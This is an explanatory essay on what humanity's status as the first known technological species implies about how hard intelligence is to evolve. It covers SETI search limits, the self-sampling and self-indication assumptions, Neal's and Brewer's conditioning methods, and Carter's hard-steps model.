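# What being the first known intelligent species implies about how hard intelligence is to evolve

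## In what sense are we the first intelligent species?

Humans are the only species known, on Earth or elsewhere, to have built electronics and changed its planet on a global scale. They have been doing this for about a century of Earth's 4.5-billion-year history. A small literature in philosophy, astronomy and evolutionary biology covers what this implies about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The question is awkward because humans are the only case to reason from and are also the ones doing the reasoning.

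"Intelligent" is a loose term. Biologists still argue about whether dolphins qualify, and Neanderthals were clearly intelligent. Most of the evidence concerns technology, which might leave traces in rock or be detectable across space, so the useful category is a technological species, meaning one that can build electronics and alter its planet. Calling humans the first such species could mean that none came before us on Earth, that none came before us in the part of the universe we can see, or that we appeared early in the period when stars can support life. The evidence for these claims varies considerably in kind and strength.

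### On Earth

Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, checked the first claim by asking whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that died out many millions of years ago. They found that it would be surprisingly difficult. Complex life has lived on land for about 400 million years, while human industry has lasted about 300 years. Only a few thousand near-complete specimens exist for all the dinosaurs that ever lived, so a species as short-lived as ours has been so far might have left no fossils. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and geologists can reach only a far smaller fraction of surfaces older than 2.5 million years. The ocean floor recycles itself, so no sediment there is older than about 170 million years. Schmidt and Frank conclude that the chance of finding artefacts or fossil bodies is small for anything older than about 4 million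 years.

The remaining evidence would be chemical. Our industrial period will probably survive in ocean sediment as a layer a few centimetres thick, with a shift in carbon isotopes from burnt fossil fuel, signs of warming and a spike in metals. Natural events have left much the same pattern. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, 56 million years ago, a rush of carbon entered the air and oceans, and temperatures rose by 5 to 7°C. Almost all the changes geologists have found from that event match the expected human layer in direction and roughly in size. Plastics, synthetic molecules or plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80.8 million years, would be much harder to explain by natural causes, but another industrial species might not have made any of them.

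Schmidt and Frank nevertheless "strongly doubt" that there was an earlier industrial civilisation. This seems right, though the absence of artefacts is only weak evidence for it. Volcanic activity coincides with many of the abrupt warmings and could account for them. Upright-walking hominids go back at least 3.7 million years, and a technological species in the deep past would presumably also have had a long line of large-brained or highly social ancestors and cousins, which would have had far more time to leave fossils than the civilisation itself. Schmidt and Frank mention this line of evidence but don't pursue it. The first claim is very probably true, but there is little direct evidence for it.

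### In the sky

The second claim starts from the observation that we see no other civilisation and none has visibly reached us. How much we can infer from this depends on how thoroughly anyone has searched.

Radio astronomers have been searching for signals from extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) since about 1960. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Wright, Kanodia and Lubar defined a search space with eight dimensions, three for a signal's position in space and one each for its frequency, bandwidth, polarisation, repetition rate and strength. They calculated that a set of large radio surveys had together covered 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of that space, about the ratio of 8,000 litres of water (a large hot tub) to the Earth's oceans. An earlier estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues was lower, ranging from 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade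 2020-2030* (2019) attributes that range to the assumed lifetime of a transmitter, anywhere from 100 years to 3 billion.

These fractions need cautious reading. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the haystack gives no weight to how likely a signal is in each part of it, so much of the unsearched volume may be volume where nobody would ever transmit. A more concrete result avoids that problem and still shows how little has been ruled out. Breakthrough Listen searched 692 nearby stars and found nothing, but Wright and colleagues calculate that this still allows for a network of one-megawatt transmitters, broadcasting continuously in all directions, spaced about a light-year apart, which is closer than the Sun is to its nearest neighbouring star.

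Searches have since sped up. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system on a South African telescope array observed about 360,000 distinct objects in three years and now adds some 29,000 a month, though the team is still analysing the results. The galaxy, by comparison, has on the order of 10¹¹ stars. The planned four-year survey described in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) would cover at most 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰ of the haystack. *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* (Starr, 2026) reports a narrow, drifting signal from the direction of the red dwarf K2-155 that survived the first attempts to weed out interference. The signal is still some way short of a detection, and Starr writes that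 concrete signs of alien life are still lacking.

Searches for waste heat have produced firmer limits. A civilisation that captured a large share of its galaxy's starlight would have to radiate that energy away, mostly as infrared. An earlier survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies in much more detail. They could account for the light of every galaxy without waste heat, and they infer with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain a civilisation capturing a quarter of the starlight. So there is decent evidence against galaxy-scale engineering, but almost none against a civilisation like ours a few hundred light-years away.

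The other half of the empty-sky observation is that nobody has come here. The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued from this in 1975 that we are alone, and the physicist Frank Tipler later argued the same. A determined species could explore the galactic disk in 50 million to a billion years, and the galaxy is about 13 billion years old. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, call the argument flawed because hardly anyone has searched systematically for probes or traces of past visits. Wright and colleagues add that although humans can now cross the Earth in days, most spots on it show no obvious sign of them. These replies work well for a visitor who passes through or leaves a small machine behind, but less well for a civilisation that settles every planet it reaches, since nobody settled this one.

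Even a thorough search that found nothing would not show that we were first. Earlier civilisations may have died out without leaving anything we could detect. There was time for them to arise before us. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that 75% of the stars in the region of the galaxy suited to life are older than the Sun. We also see distant galaxies as they were millions or billions of years ago, so we could not see any civilisation that has arisen there since. The evidence supports only a weaker version of the second claim, namely that no very conspicuous civilisation came before us within view.

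### In the age of stars

The third claim is the best supported. Stars will go on shining for roughly 10 trillion years, and the universe is 13.8 billion years old, so we are in about the first 0.1% of that era, as Kipping (2025) points out in *Solar Hegemony*. We could be early without being first, though, because the Sun formed later than most of the stars that have formed so far. Vidal and colleagues quote one estimate that 86% of the stars born in the galaxy formed before it. Whether our early date is surprising depends largely on M dwarfs, the small, dim, very long-lived stars that make up about three-quarters of all stars and nearly all of those in the distant future. If their planets cannot produce observers, observers are unlikely to arise during most of those 10 trillion years, and our early date is less surprising.

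None of the three claims means that we are alone. If a thousand technological species eventually arise in a galaxy, the first of them will find no sign of others there, just as it would if no others were ever going to arise.

### Evidence that includes the observer

Reasoning from any of this runs into an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where an observer exists. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) is the standard book on the subject. For example, none of your ancestors died in childhood. However many generations you trace, you can't infer from their survival how dangerous childhood used to be, because the children who died have no descendants to look them up. In the same way, any species that studies its planet's history will find that every step needed to produce it happened, however unlikely those steps were.

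Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this more exact. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, its odds form is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

Here P(A | E) means the probability of A given E. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under A to its probability under B. Given that you exist, your ancestors certainly survived childhood, whether childhood mortality was 5% or 50%. That ratio is therefore 1, and the odds do not change.

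This assumes that "given that you are here to ask" is the right way to handle your own existence, which philosophers dispute. The two main rules are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Under SIA, you also favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they imply.

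SSA and SIA can give very different odds, as an invented case shows. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, each with 1,000 planets that have the same number of clever animals. In the lonely world only one of those planets ever produces a technological species, and in the crowded world 100 do. You find that you belong to a technological species. If your reference class contains only members of such species, the odds under SSA stay at 1 to 1, because everyone in the class would find the same thing in either world. Under SIA they become 100 to 1 in favour of the crowded world, which has 100 times as many people in your position. Now suppose you also learn that your species was the first. Under SSA that was certain in the lonely world and had a 1 in 100 chance in the crowded one, so the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the lonely world. Under SIA the two factors of 100 cancel, and the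 odds return to 1 to 1.

| Rule | Odds, crowded to lonely, on finding you belong to a technological species | Odds after also learning it was the first |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of technological species only | 1 : 1 | 1 : 100 |
| SSA, class of all clever animals | 100 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| SIA | 100 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

The middle row is a problem for SSA, because including the other clever animals in the reference class changes the answer by a factor of 100, although nothing about either world has changed. The introductory essay *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?* gives a simpler example of the same difficulty. A coin toss for each of two rooms decides whether it holds a girl or a rock, and a girl wakes up in one of them. SSA gives a probability of 1/3 that the other room also holds a girl, and SIA gives 1/2. If the rock is replaced with a boy, SSA gives 1/2 as well,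 because boys are observers and rocks are not. The essay then asks about jellyfish and chimpanzees, and SSA has no obvious answer. SIA avoids the problem, but it treats your mere existence as evidence that the world is full of people, and the essay concludes that nobody has found a good philosophical justification for that.

The last column of the table applies to humans only if we are the first intelligent species, and we know from the searches only that no earlier one has been found.

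### A product of many steps

Even if all of this were settled and we knew the chance that a suitable planet produces a technological species, we still would not know which part of the process is difficult. The astronomer Frank Drake's 1961 equation shows why. It estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out detectable signals by multiplying the rate at which stars form by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then communications technology, and the time for which a civilisation stays detectable. The biological part is a product of probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

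Schmidt and Frank quote a calculation in which that product would have to be as small as 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻²² per habitable-zone planet for humans to be the only technological species in the history of the universe. If everything else were nearly certain, the lower figure could come from one step with a chance of 10⁻²⁴, two steps at 10⁻¹² each, or 24 steps at one in ten. The origin of life might be the extremely unlikely step, with intelligence almost certain to follow, or life might arise easily and almost never lead to intelligence. We would expect to find no other technological species in any of these cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about the individual steps, such as when each happened on Earth and whether it happened more than once. The hard-steps model, for instance, uses the timing.

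This reasoning affects whether we think the origin of life, of complex cells, or of minds like ours was unlikely, and so what we expect to find on other planets. It can also change what we believe about our future. If the steps that led to us were improbable enough, they explain why we see no other civilizations. If they were easy, something else must explain it. One possibility is that species that reach our stage rarely last long enough to be seen, which is the worry behind the Great Filter argument.

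## Does our existence show that intelligence evolves easily?

Earth is the only planet with life that anyone has examined, and it produced a technological species. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why this one success may not be evidence that the steps behind us were fairly easy. They compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution needs extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, and does so on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

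Because of the observation selection effect, "it happened here" seems to fit both hypotheses equally well.

This assumes that somebody is around to make the observation. Neal (2006) puts the number of stars in the observable universe at roughly 10²² in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. If these were the only stars, and each had a living planet, the chance of even one technological species under Hard Intelligence would be about 10⁻⁹⁷⁸, and our existence would refute the hypothesis. Hard Intelligence is therefore viable only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. This is plausible, since most cosmological theories favoured an infinite universe when Neal wrote.

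### What SSA and SIA each conclude

Every evolved intelligent being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. So if the universe is large enough and the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then under SSA our existence does not change the odds between the two hypotheses. The same is true of anything else our existence required. Shulman and Bostrom mention nervous systems, complex cells, the origin of life, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics. Any of these could have been extremely improbable, and we could not tell just from the fact that we have them.

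Unlike intelligence, a trait that observers can exist without is probably common if we find it on Earth, provided we had no strong reason to think it rare. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets that have observers. Observers can live on a planet without echolocation, so finding it on Earth moves the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of its being common. Under SSA, evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve therefore has to come from details that could have been different for someone in our position, such as when the steps toward intelligence happened or whether other animal lineages also took some of them.

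SIA gives a very different answer. It multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis implies that many times more people in our position. No ordinary evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if biology made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than Non-hard Intelligence, a believer in SIA should still risk ten billion dollars to win one cent by betting against Hard Intelligence.

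SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because it favours hypotheses with more observers who see what we see, and we see a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce us. If intelligence usually arose quickly, more planets would have it, but fewer would have got it as late as ours did. This seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence typically takes several billion years and arises on many living planets but not all. The empty sky also limits how easy intelligence can be, because in a crowded galaxy someone might have settled Earth before we evolved. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) treats the conflict between the crowded universe SIA predicts and the absence of any sign of aliens as a reason to suspect that something suppresses observers, and when in a species' history that happens matters for our own future.

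SIA also has odder consequences. If you give any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us, SIA turns it into certainty. If you give a small probability to advanced civilisations running huge numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours, SIA can make it nearly certain that we are simulated. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about the world almost entirely from reflection.

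Shulman and Bostrom took up the question because of an argument about artificial intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. This argument works only if evolution did not need extreme luck. Shulman and Bostrom found strong support for that premise under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA. By late 2026 the conclusion depends much less on the argument from evolution, because engineers have built systems that rival experts in much of mathematics and programming. Their success is some evidence that workable designs for intelligence are not extremely rare. It is weaker evidence about how hard those designs were for evolution to find, because the engineers trained their systems on human writing, which is itself a product of evolved intelligence.

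### Being first in a region

So far the only evidence considered has been that we exist. An original calculation shows how much being first adds to it. Suppose the universe is divided into many regions of equal size, and technological species arise in them independently and at random, with an average of M per region. The number in any one region then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent chance events, and the probability that a region has none is e⁻ᴹ.

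A region has a first species whenever it has any species at all, so there are on average 1 − e⁻ᴹ first species per region, out of M species in total. The share of species that are first in their region is therefore:

(1 − e⁻ᴹ) / M

If all species have equally many members, this is also the chance that a randomly chosen member of a technological species belongs to a first one, which makes it the likelihood of our being first under SSA. Under SIA we multiply by the number of observers, which is proportional to M, and M cancels:

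M × (1 − e⁻ᴹ) / M = 1 − e⁻ᴹ

| Average number of species per region, M | Likelihood of being first under SSA | Weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.00995 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

When M = 0.01, about 99 regions in 100 stay empty for ever and nearly every species is the first in its region, whereas when M = 10 only about one species in ten is. Learning that we are first therefore favours rarity by about 10 to 1 under SSA. Under SIA the evidence favours commonness by about 100 to 1, because practically every region has a first species when M is 10 and only one in a hundred has one when M is 0.01. Someone who initially considered the two values equally likely would end up giving M = 10 a probability of 9% under SSA and 99% under SIA.

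However, SIA favors neither M = 10 nor M = 1,000 by much. Each region has one first species in either case, and later species don't add to the number of people who find themselves first. SIA favored neither the lonely world nor the crowded one for the same reason. So someone who accepts SIA and knows that we are first can infer that M is probably not far below 1, but has no reason to think it is far above 1.

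SSA has a similar limitation, but at small values of M. It favours M = 10 over M = 1,000 by 100 to 1, but it barely distinguishes M = 0.01 from values billions of times smaller, because the likelihood can only rise from 0.995 to 1. Anyone who concludes from SSA that intelligence is extremely rare, and not just uncommon, is relying mostly on their prior.

The model makes large simplifications, including the assumption that we are first. M also depends on the size of the region, since 0.001 species per galaxy is the same as 1,000 per million galaxies. The sensible choice is the volume in which we would have noticed an earlier species, which is small for a civilisation like ours and much larger for one that rebuilds galaxies. Species may also differ greatly in population. If the first species in a region usually filled it and kept others from arising, most observers would belong to first species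 however easily intelligence evolved, so being first would tell us little under SSA.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The two rules can give answers that differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same evidence, so it matters which is right. The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment that Bostrom and Ćirković use in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two, which look equally plausible. The cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers if the first theory is true, and a trillion times more if the second is true. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

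Bostrom and Ćirković think this comes close to proving that SIA is absurd. The physicist Ken Olum, who had defended SIA, accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally likely to begin with, but suggested that they might not be. If a stranger asks for a dollar today and promises to repay you with more tomorrow, you should believe him less the more he promises. Perhaps a theory is likewise less likely to be true the larger the universe it describes.

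Bostrom and Ćirković answered with a second story, which is much closer to the question of how easily intelligence evolves. The two theories now agree on the size of the cosmos but differ by a factor of a trillion in how densely observers occur. Under either theory, civilisations are too far apart to see one another. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that the denser theory is true, but an experiment indicates that it is false. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so he still puts the odds at a million to one in his favour and accepts a second bet. Distrusting large universes would not change his odds, because both universes are the same size.

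One response is that SSA can make people just as presumptuous. Adelstein (*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, 2024) imagines archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans very much like us once lived. A believer in SSA would have to tell them their data must be wrong, because if so many people had lived before us, it would be very surprising to be alive as late as now.

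Adelstein also offers a thought experiment meant to make the philosopher's reasoning look natural. There are an enormous number of eggs, and either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. You find that you have hatched. This seems to be excellent evidence that they all hatch. It clearly would be if everyone had been awake inside their egg for a few seconds beforehand, and Adelstein argues that those few seconds cannot matter.

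Someone awake inside an egg can wonder whether it will hatch, and learns something when it does. But if nobody exists before hatching, the bad outcome could not have happened to anyone. The two sides disagree about whether you should think of your existence as a lucky draw from a pool of possible people, so the egg example is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts SIA.

Adelstein's most practical point is that nobody should be certain of SIA. A philosopher who thought SIA 90% likely to be right, and SSA 10%, would still give the sparser theory a probability of about 5%, which is plenty of reason to run the experiment. The same averaging weakens conclusions about how rare intelligence is. Someone who trusted SSA and SIA equally, and began undecided between M = 10 and M = 0.01, would end up giving M = 10 a probability of about 54%, close to the 50% they started with.

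### A view from inside the Sun

Neal thinks that the philosopher of the second story is right, and his argument uses an old theory by the astronomer Marochnik that Earth-like planets can form only in a narrow band containing a fraction f of the galaxy, perhaps 1% to 10%. Suppose we consider this theory and the alternative, that such planets form everywhere, equally likely, and then find that the Sun lies inside the band. Under SSA, this discovery favours Marochnik's theory by a factor of 1/f, or between 10 and 100, since everyone would live in the band if he were right and only a fraction f of people would otherwise. SIA first multiplies the odds of his theory by f because it allows fewer observers, so the discovery only brings them back to even.

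Suppose a dozen intelligent beings also live in the atmosphere of every star, including the Sun, whichever theory is true. Those in the Sun learn that their star lies in the band and has an inhabited planet. Neal compares them to someone who wonders whether a certain fish lives in all lakes or only in acidic ones, and who finds it in an acidic lake. The fish would be there under either theory, so finding it favours neither. The beings in the Sun therefore stay at even odds, which is also the answer under SIA. We have the same evidence as they do and could discuss it with them, so it would be strange for us to favour Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1.

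Believers in SSA can restore agreement by putting humans and star-beings into one reference class. But then the answer depends on how many star-beings there are, which seems to have no bearing on where planets form. Everyone favours Marochnik by a factor of 1/f if there are a dozen per star, but stays at even odds if there are trillions.

This defends SIA better than the egg example does, because it shows a problem with the opposing view. It also applies to how easily intelligence evolves, since that is a question about how densely observers occur. Neal has no such argument for theories that differ in the size of the universe. He doubts that anyone can assign sensible prior probabilities to those theories, and he draws no conclusion from the first story.

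### Choosing a reference class

The star-beings are one example of a more general difficulty for SSA, which is that its answers depend on the choice of reference class. In the lonely and crowded worlds, including clever animals in the class changed the odds by a factor of 100. Bostrom accepts that the class can't be so wide that it includes rocks, or so narrow that it leaves out everyone born before you, but many choices remain between those limits. He considers the group of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Even if you are sure that this group will die out exactly when humanity does, the probability you get for its dying out by 2100 depends on whether you count yourself a random member of that group or a random human.

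Bostrom concludes that the choice of reference class is unavoidably subjective in part, and he compares it to the choice of a prior. Neal objects that a choice of reference class, unlike a prior, expresses no belief about the world, so it should not change what we think about extinction or evolution.

Under SIA, the choice of reference class largely stops mattering. A bigger class gives a bigger boost to hypotheses on which it has many members, but it also makes you a smaller part of the class, and the two effects cancel exactly. Neal considers the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. Earth has about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as people. Under SSA, with all intelligent beings as the class, you should consider the theory 10²¹ times less likely, because if it were true you would almost certainly be a bacterium. Under SIA, the theory first gains a factor of 10²¹, which this penalty then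 cancels. Not being a bacterium hardly seems to be evidence about what bacteria are like, so SIA gives the more sensible answer here, though indirectly.

### Using everything you know

Neal's own proposal drops both rules. He holds that you should always reason from all your evidence, since irrelevant details will do no harm. Your evidence includes every memory you have, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher. You then work out how probable each hypothesis makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists somewhere, ignoring the fact that you are that person. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), where "indexical" refers to information about who, where or when you are.

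In one thought experiment, a group of between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely, go into separate rooms and each toss a coin three times. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only the fact that somebody got that sequence, the probability that the group has 20 people rises from 5% to 6.9%. But you also know that this person has your age, schooling and tastes. Such a person is 20 times as likely to turn up in a group of 20 as in a group of one, which raises the probability to 9.5%. You would get the same answer by reasoning from the fact that you in particular were there.

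FNC needs no reference class. In any universe of reasonable size it gives the same results as SIA, for the same reason that a larger group is more likely to include someone who shares your taste in puddings. It therefore has the same tendency to favour crowded universes, which Neal reins in by bringing in the empty sky. Let p be the chance that someone with your memories arises on Earth if no other species interferes. Other species arise elsewhere at a rate proportional to p, because the same unknown facts about planets, life and intelligence govern both. Let V measure how much opportunity there has been for others to arise within reach of us, and let f stand for how likely such a species is to colonise Earth or make itself known. The expected number of species that interfere is then fpV, and:

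P(someone with your memories exists) = p × e^(−fpV)

Making intelligence easier raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is greatest when fpV = 1, that is, when we should have expected about one other species to have got in the way. So under FNC, easier evolution becomes less probable beyond that point. In the region model, the SIA weight only levelled off as M grew, because a crowded region still has a first species. Neal's calculation gives a different result because it takes our actual date into account, and the first species in a crowded region would tend to arrive early.

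FNC can have a small effect on the estimate for any single step. Neal considers a factor such as the chance that multicellular life evolves from single cells, which averages 0.111 before applying FNC. FNC raises the average to 0.137 if other species can't interfere with us. With V at 10 on his scale, the average stays at 0.111, so FNC would give a philosopher little basis for a presumptuous conclusion in that case.

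FNC has more trouble with an infinite universe. Neal estimates that there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories, so even a universe with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ living planets would probably contain nobody else with yours. In an infinite universe, though, someone with your memories is certain to exist however hard intelligence is to evolve, so FNC can't be used to infer how hard it is. Neal advises ignoring infinity for now, which is a real weakness in a method for reasoning about the cosmos.

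### Existing and being picked

A recent alternative puts back the information that Neal left out. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, develop full indexical conditioning (FIC), an idea that Neal had mentioned and passed over. Their reasoner, Alice, multiplies the probability that someone with her memories exists by the probability that she is the one picked at random from all the observers there are:

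P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is picked | Alice exists)

The first factor is Neal's and the second resembles SSA. Suppose you run a program that simulates a universe. If no beings arise, the program reports that there were none. If some do, it shows you the details of one chosen at random, and you have to work out what the universe is like.

Brewer and colleagues apply this to N sites where life could arise. At each site life begins with probability θ, and if it does, observers follow with probability φ. Any given site with observers has a tiny chance ε of producing Alice. Under FNC the likelihood is approximately Nθφε, which strongly favours abundant life. If Alice starts out with her beliefs about θ and φ spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, she becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one site in a thousand. She could reach this conclusion in a prison cell, without ever having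 seen the sky. Brewer and colleagues consider it as presumptuous as anything in the philosopher's story. When they include the second factor, the likelihood becomes:

ε × [1 − (1 − θφ)ᴺ]

The part in brackets is the probability that observers arise on at least one site. It is close to 1 when θφ is well above 1/N and falls towards zero as θφ drops below 1/N. Alice's existence therefore rules out only worlds in which observers were unlikely to arise anywhere. With a million sites, she can reject chances far below one in a million per site, but she learns almost nothing about which of the higher chances is correct.

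The curve has the same shape as 1 − e⁻ᴹ in the region model, except that M is now the expected number of species in the whole universe. If the universe almost certainly contains someone, FIC agrees with SSA on how to weigh the further evidence of being first in a region, and favours an expected 0.01 species per region over 10 by about 10 to 1. Hard Intelligence likewise remains possible in a large enough universe.

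Brewer and colleagues also claim to have solved the reference-class problem. Suppose Alice is Welsh and knows nothing about the populations of countries. If she counts herself as a random person from Wales or the United States, being Welsh is evidence that Wales has a large share of their combined population. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, being Welsh is evidence that Wales has a large share of that bigger population. But this second share is the first multiplied by the fraction of the bigger population that lives in Wales or the United States. She therefore learns the same thing about Wales compared with the United States from either class, provided her prior beliefs about the first share and that fraction are independent. The class only has to be at least as large as the population she is asking about.

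This works for Wales, but it is less clear that it works for the evolution of intelligence. The question of how often clever animals give rise to a technological species concerns all clever animals, including those that never did. By Brewer and colleagues' rule, the reference class should then include them too, and finding yourself a human rather than a dolphin would be evidence that technological species evolve easily. Their own calculation uses the class of conscious observers, a term they deliberately leave vague, and they expect that a different class would hardly change the result. But including the clever animals made a hundredfold difference in the example of the lonely and crowded worlds. Until we know whether dolphins belong in the class, FIC does not settle how much we can infer from our existence about the step from clever animals to a technological species.

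## How many hard steps does the timing of our arrival suggest?

Under SSA, the date of our arrival can be evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, unlike the mere fact that we exist, because a technological species could appear early or late in its planet's life. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter (1983), presents an argument based on that date, and most later work on the subject extends or disputes that argument.

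### Carter's coincidence

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years in total, so evolution took about half the Sun's lifetime to produce us. Carter thought this needed explaining. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and stars last a long time because gravity is weak. These causes seem unrelated, so the two timescales could easily have differed by a factor of a million.

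The typical time is the average time a planet like ours would need to produce a technological species if it stayed habitable forever. If the typical time were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, say 10 million years, we would expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. Earth is not young, and Carter could think of no reason why we would have arrived so late.

If intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as the Sun lasts, the timing of our arrival would be unsurprising, but the match between the biological and astrophysical timescales would be a coincidence. Carter was prepared to consider this only if there were convincing evidence against both alternatives, that the typical time is much shorter or much longer than the Sun's lifetime.

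That leaves the possibility that intelligence typically takes much longer than the Sun's lifetime to evolve. Most planets like ours would then lose their star before intelligence evolved. It would evolve in time on only a few, and evolving long before the star died would be even less likely. Observers should therefore find that they took about as long to evolve as their star allowed, as we did. Carter chose this explanation and concluded that civilisations like ours are probably exceedingly rare.

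His case against a short typical time is strong, unless something delayed evolution. His case for a very long typical time, rather than one of about 10 Gyr, is weaker, because both fit the date of our arrival about equally well and the choice between them depends only on the prior. Suppose the typical time is initially equally likely to fall in any of 20 successive factors of ten, with ten below the Sun's lifetime, one around it and nine above. Our date all but eliminates the short times and leaves odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a typical time far longer than the Sun's lifetime. A biologist who was sure it could not exceed 300 Gyr would be left with roughly even odds. Applying SIA reverses the conclusion. If evolution needed one lucky event with an average wait of a million Gyr, only about 1 planet in 100,000 would succeed, and SIA would divide the odds of that hypothesis by about 100,000.

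### How hard steps are spaced

Carter modelled the route to civilisation as a series of necessary steps, each with a constant chance of happening per unit of time. He left out easy steps, such as the evolution of eyes, because they are almost certain to happen in time. Suppose n hard steps remain and must happen in a fixed order, with rates r₁ to rₙ, so the average wait for the first is 1/r₁. Let T be the length of the habitable window.

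The chance that a step with rate r happens in a short interval dt is r dt, provided it has not happened already. A hard step almost certainly hasn't, so we can ignore that condition. The chance that the steps happen in n particular short intervals is then r₁r₂…rₙ multiplied by the lengths of the intervals, whichever intervals we pick. To get the total chance of success, we add this up over every set of times in the right order. If order didn't matter, each of the n times could fall anywhere in the window, which would give Tⁿ. But n steps can come in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and only one is right, so:

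P(all n steps happen within T) ≈ r₁r₂…rₙ × Tⁿ / n!

Every correctly ordered set of times is also equally likely. Successful histories therefore look as if someone had thrown n darts at random at a line of length T and numbered them from left to right. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and by symmetry all the pieces have the same average length:

average gap = T / (n + 1)

The last piece is the time left between the final step and the end of the window. The rates have dropped out.

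Suppose life has 5.4 Gyr to complete two hard steps with average waits of 50 Gyr and 50,000 Gyr. The chance of completing both is about 0.02 × 0.00002 × 5.4² / 2, or roughly 6 in a million. On the planets that succeed, each step takes about 1.8 Gyr on average, and about 1.8 Gyr remain. If both steps had average waits of 50,000 Gyr, success would be a thousand times less likely, but the average gaps would still be about 1.8 Gyr.

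The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this in *The Great Filter* (1998) with five locks that you have one hour to open by trial and error. On average they would take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours, so you will nearly always fail. When you do open all five, the two easy locks take about 35 seconds and 4½ minutes, close to their usual times. The one-hour lock takes about 12 minutes, and the 10-hour and 100-hour locks take about 14 minutes each, leaving about 14 minutes to spare.

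Timing can therefore indicate how many hard steps there were, but we can infer little from it about how hard each one was. If complex cells and animals were both hard to evolve, we can't conclude that complex cells were harder, even if they took longer to appear.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that cancer researchers introduced the same model in 1953. Human cancers typically need six or seven mutations, each of which would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in any one cell. The power law holds for the ages at which people develop cancer. Researchers sometimes use it to infer the number of mutations from many patients, but we have only one planet from which to infer the number of hard steps.

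### Estimates of the number

The formula implies that the chance of having finished by time t, given success by T, is (t/T)ⁿ. The more hard steps there are, the closer to the end of the window the last one tends to fall. Carter took the window to be the Sun's 10 Gyr, which puts us near the middle, and concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps. This surprised him, since the fossil record had led him to expect a great many. To explain the mismatch, he suggested that the window might be shorter than the Sun's lifetime, or that many apparently important developments, such as the placenta, might have been unnecessary for civilisation, which could perhaps have arisen in egg-laying animals.

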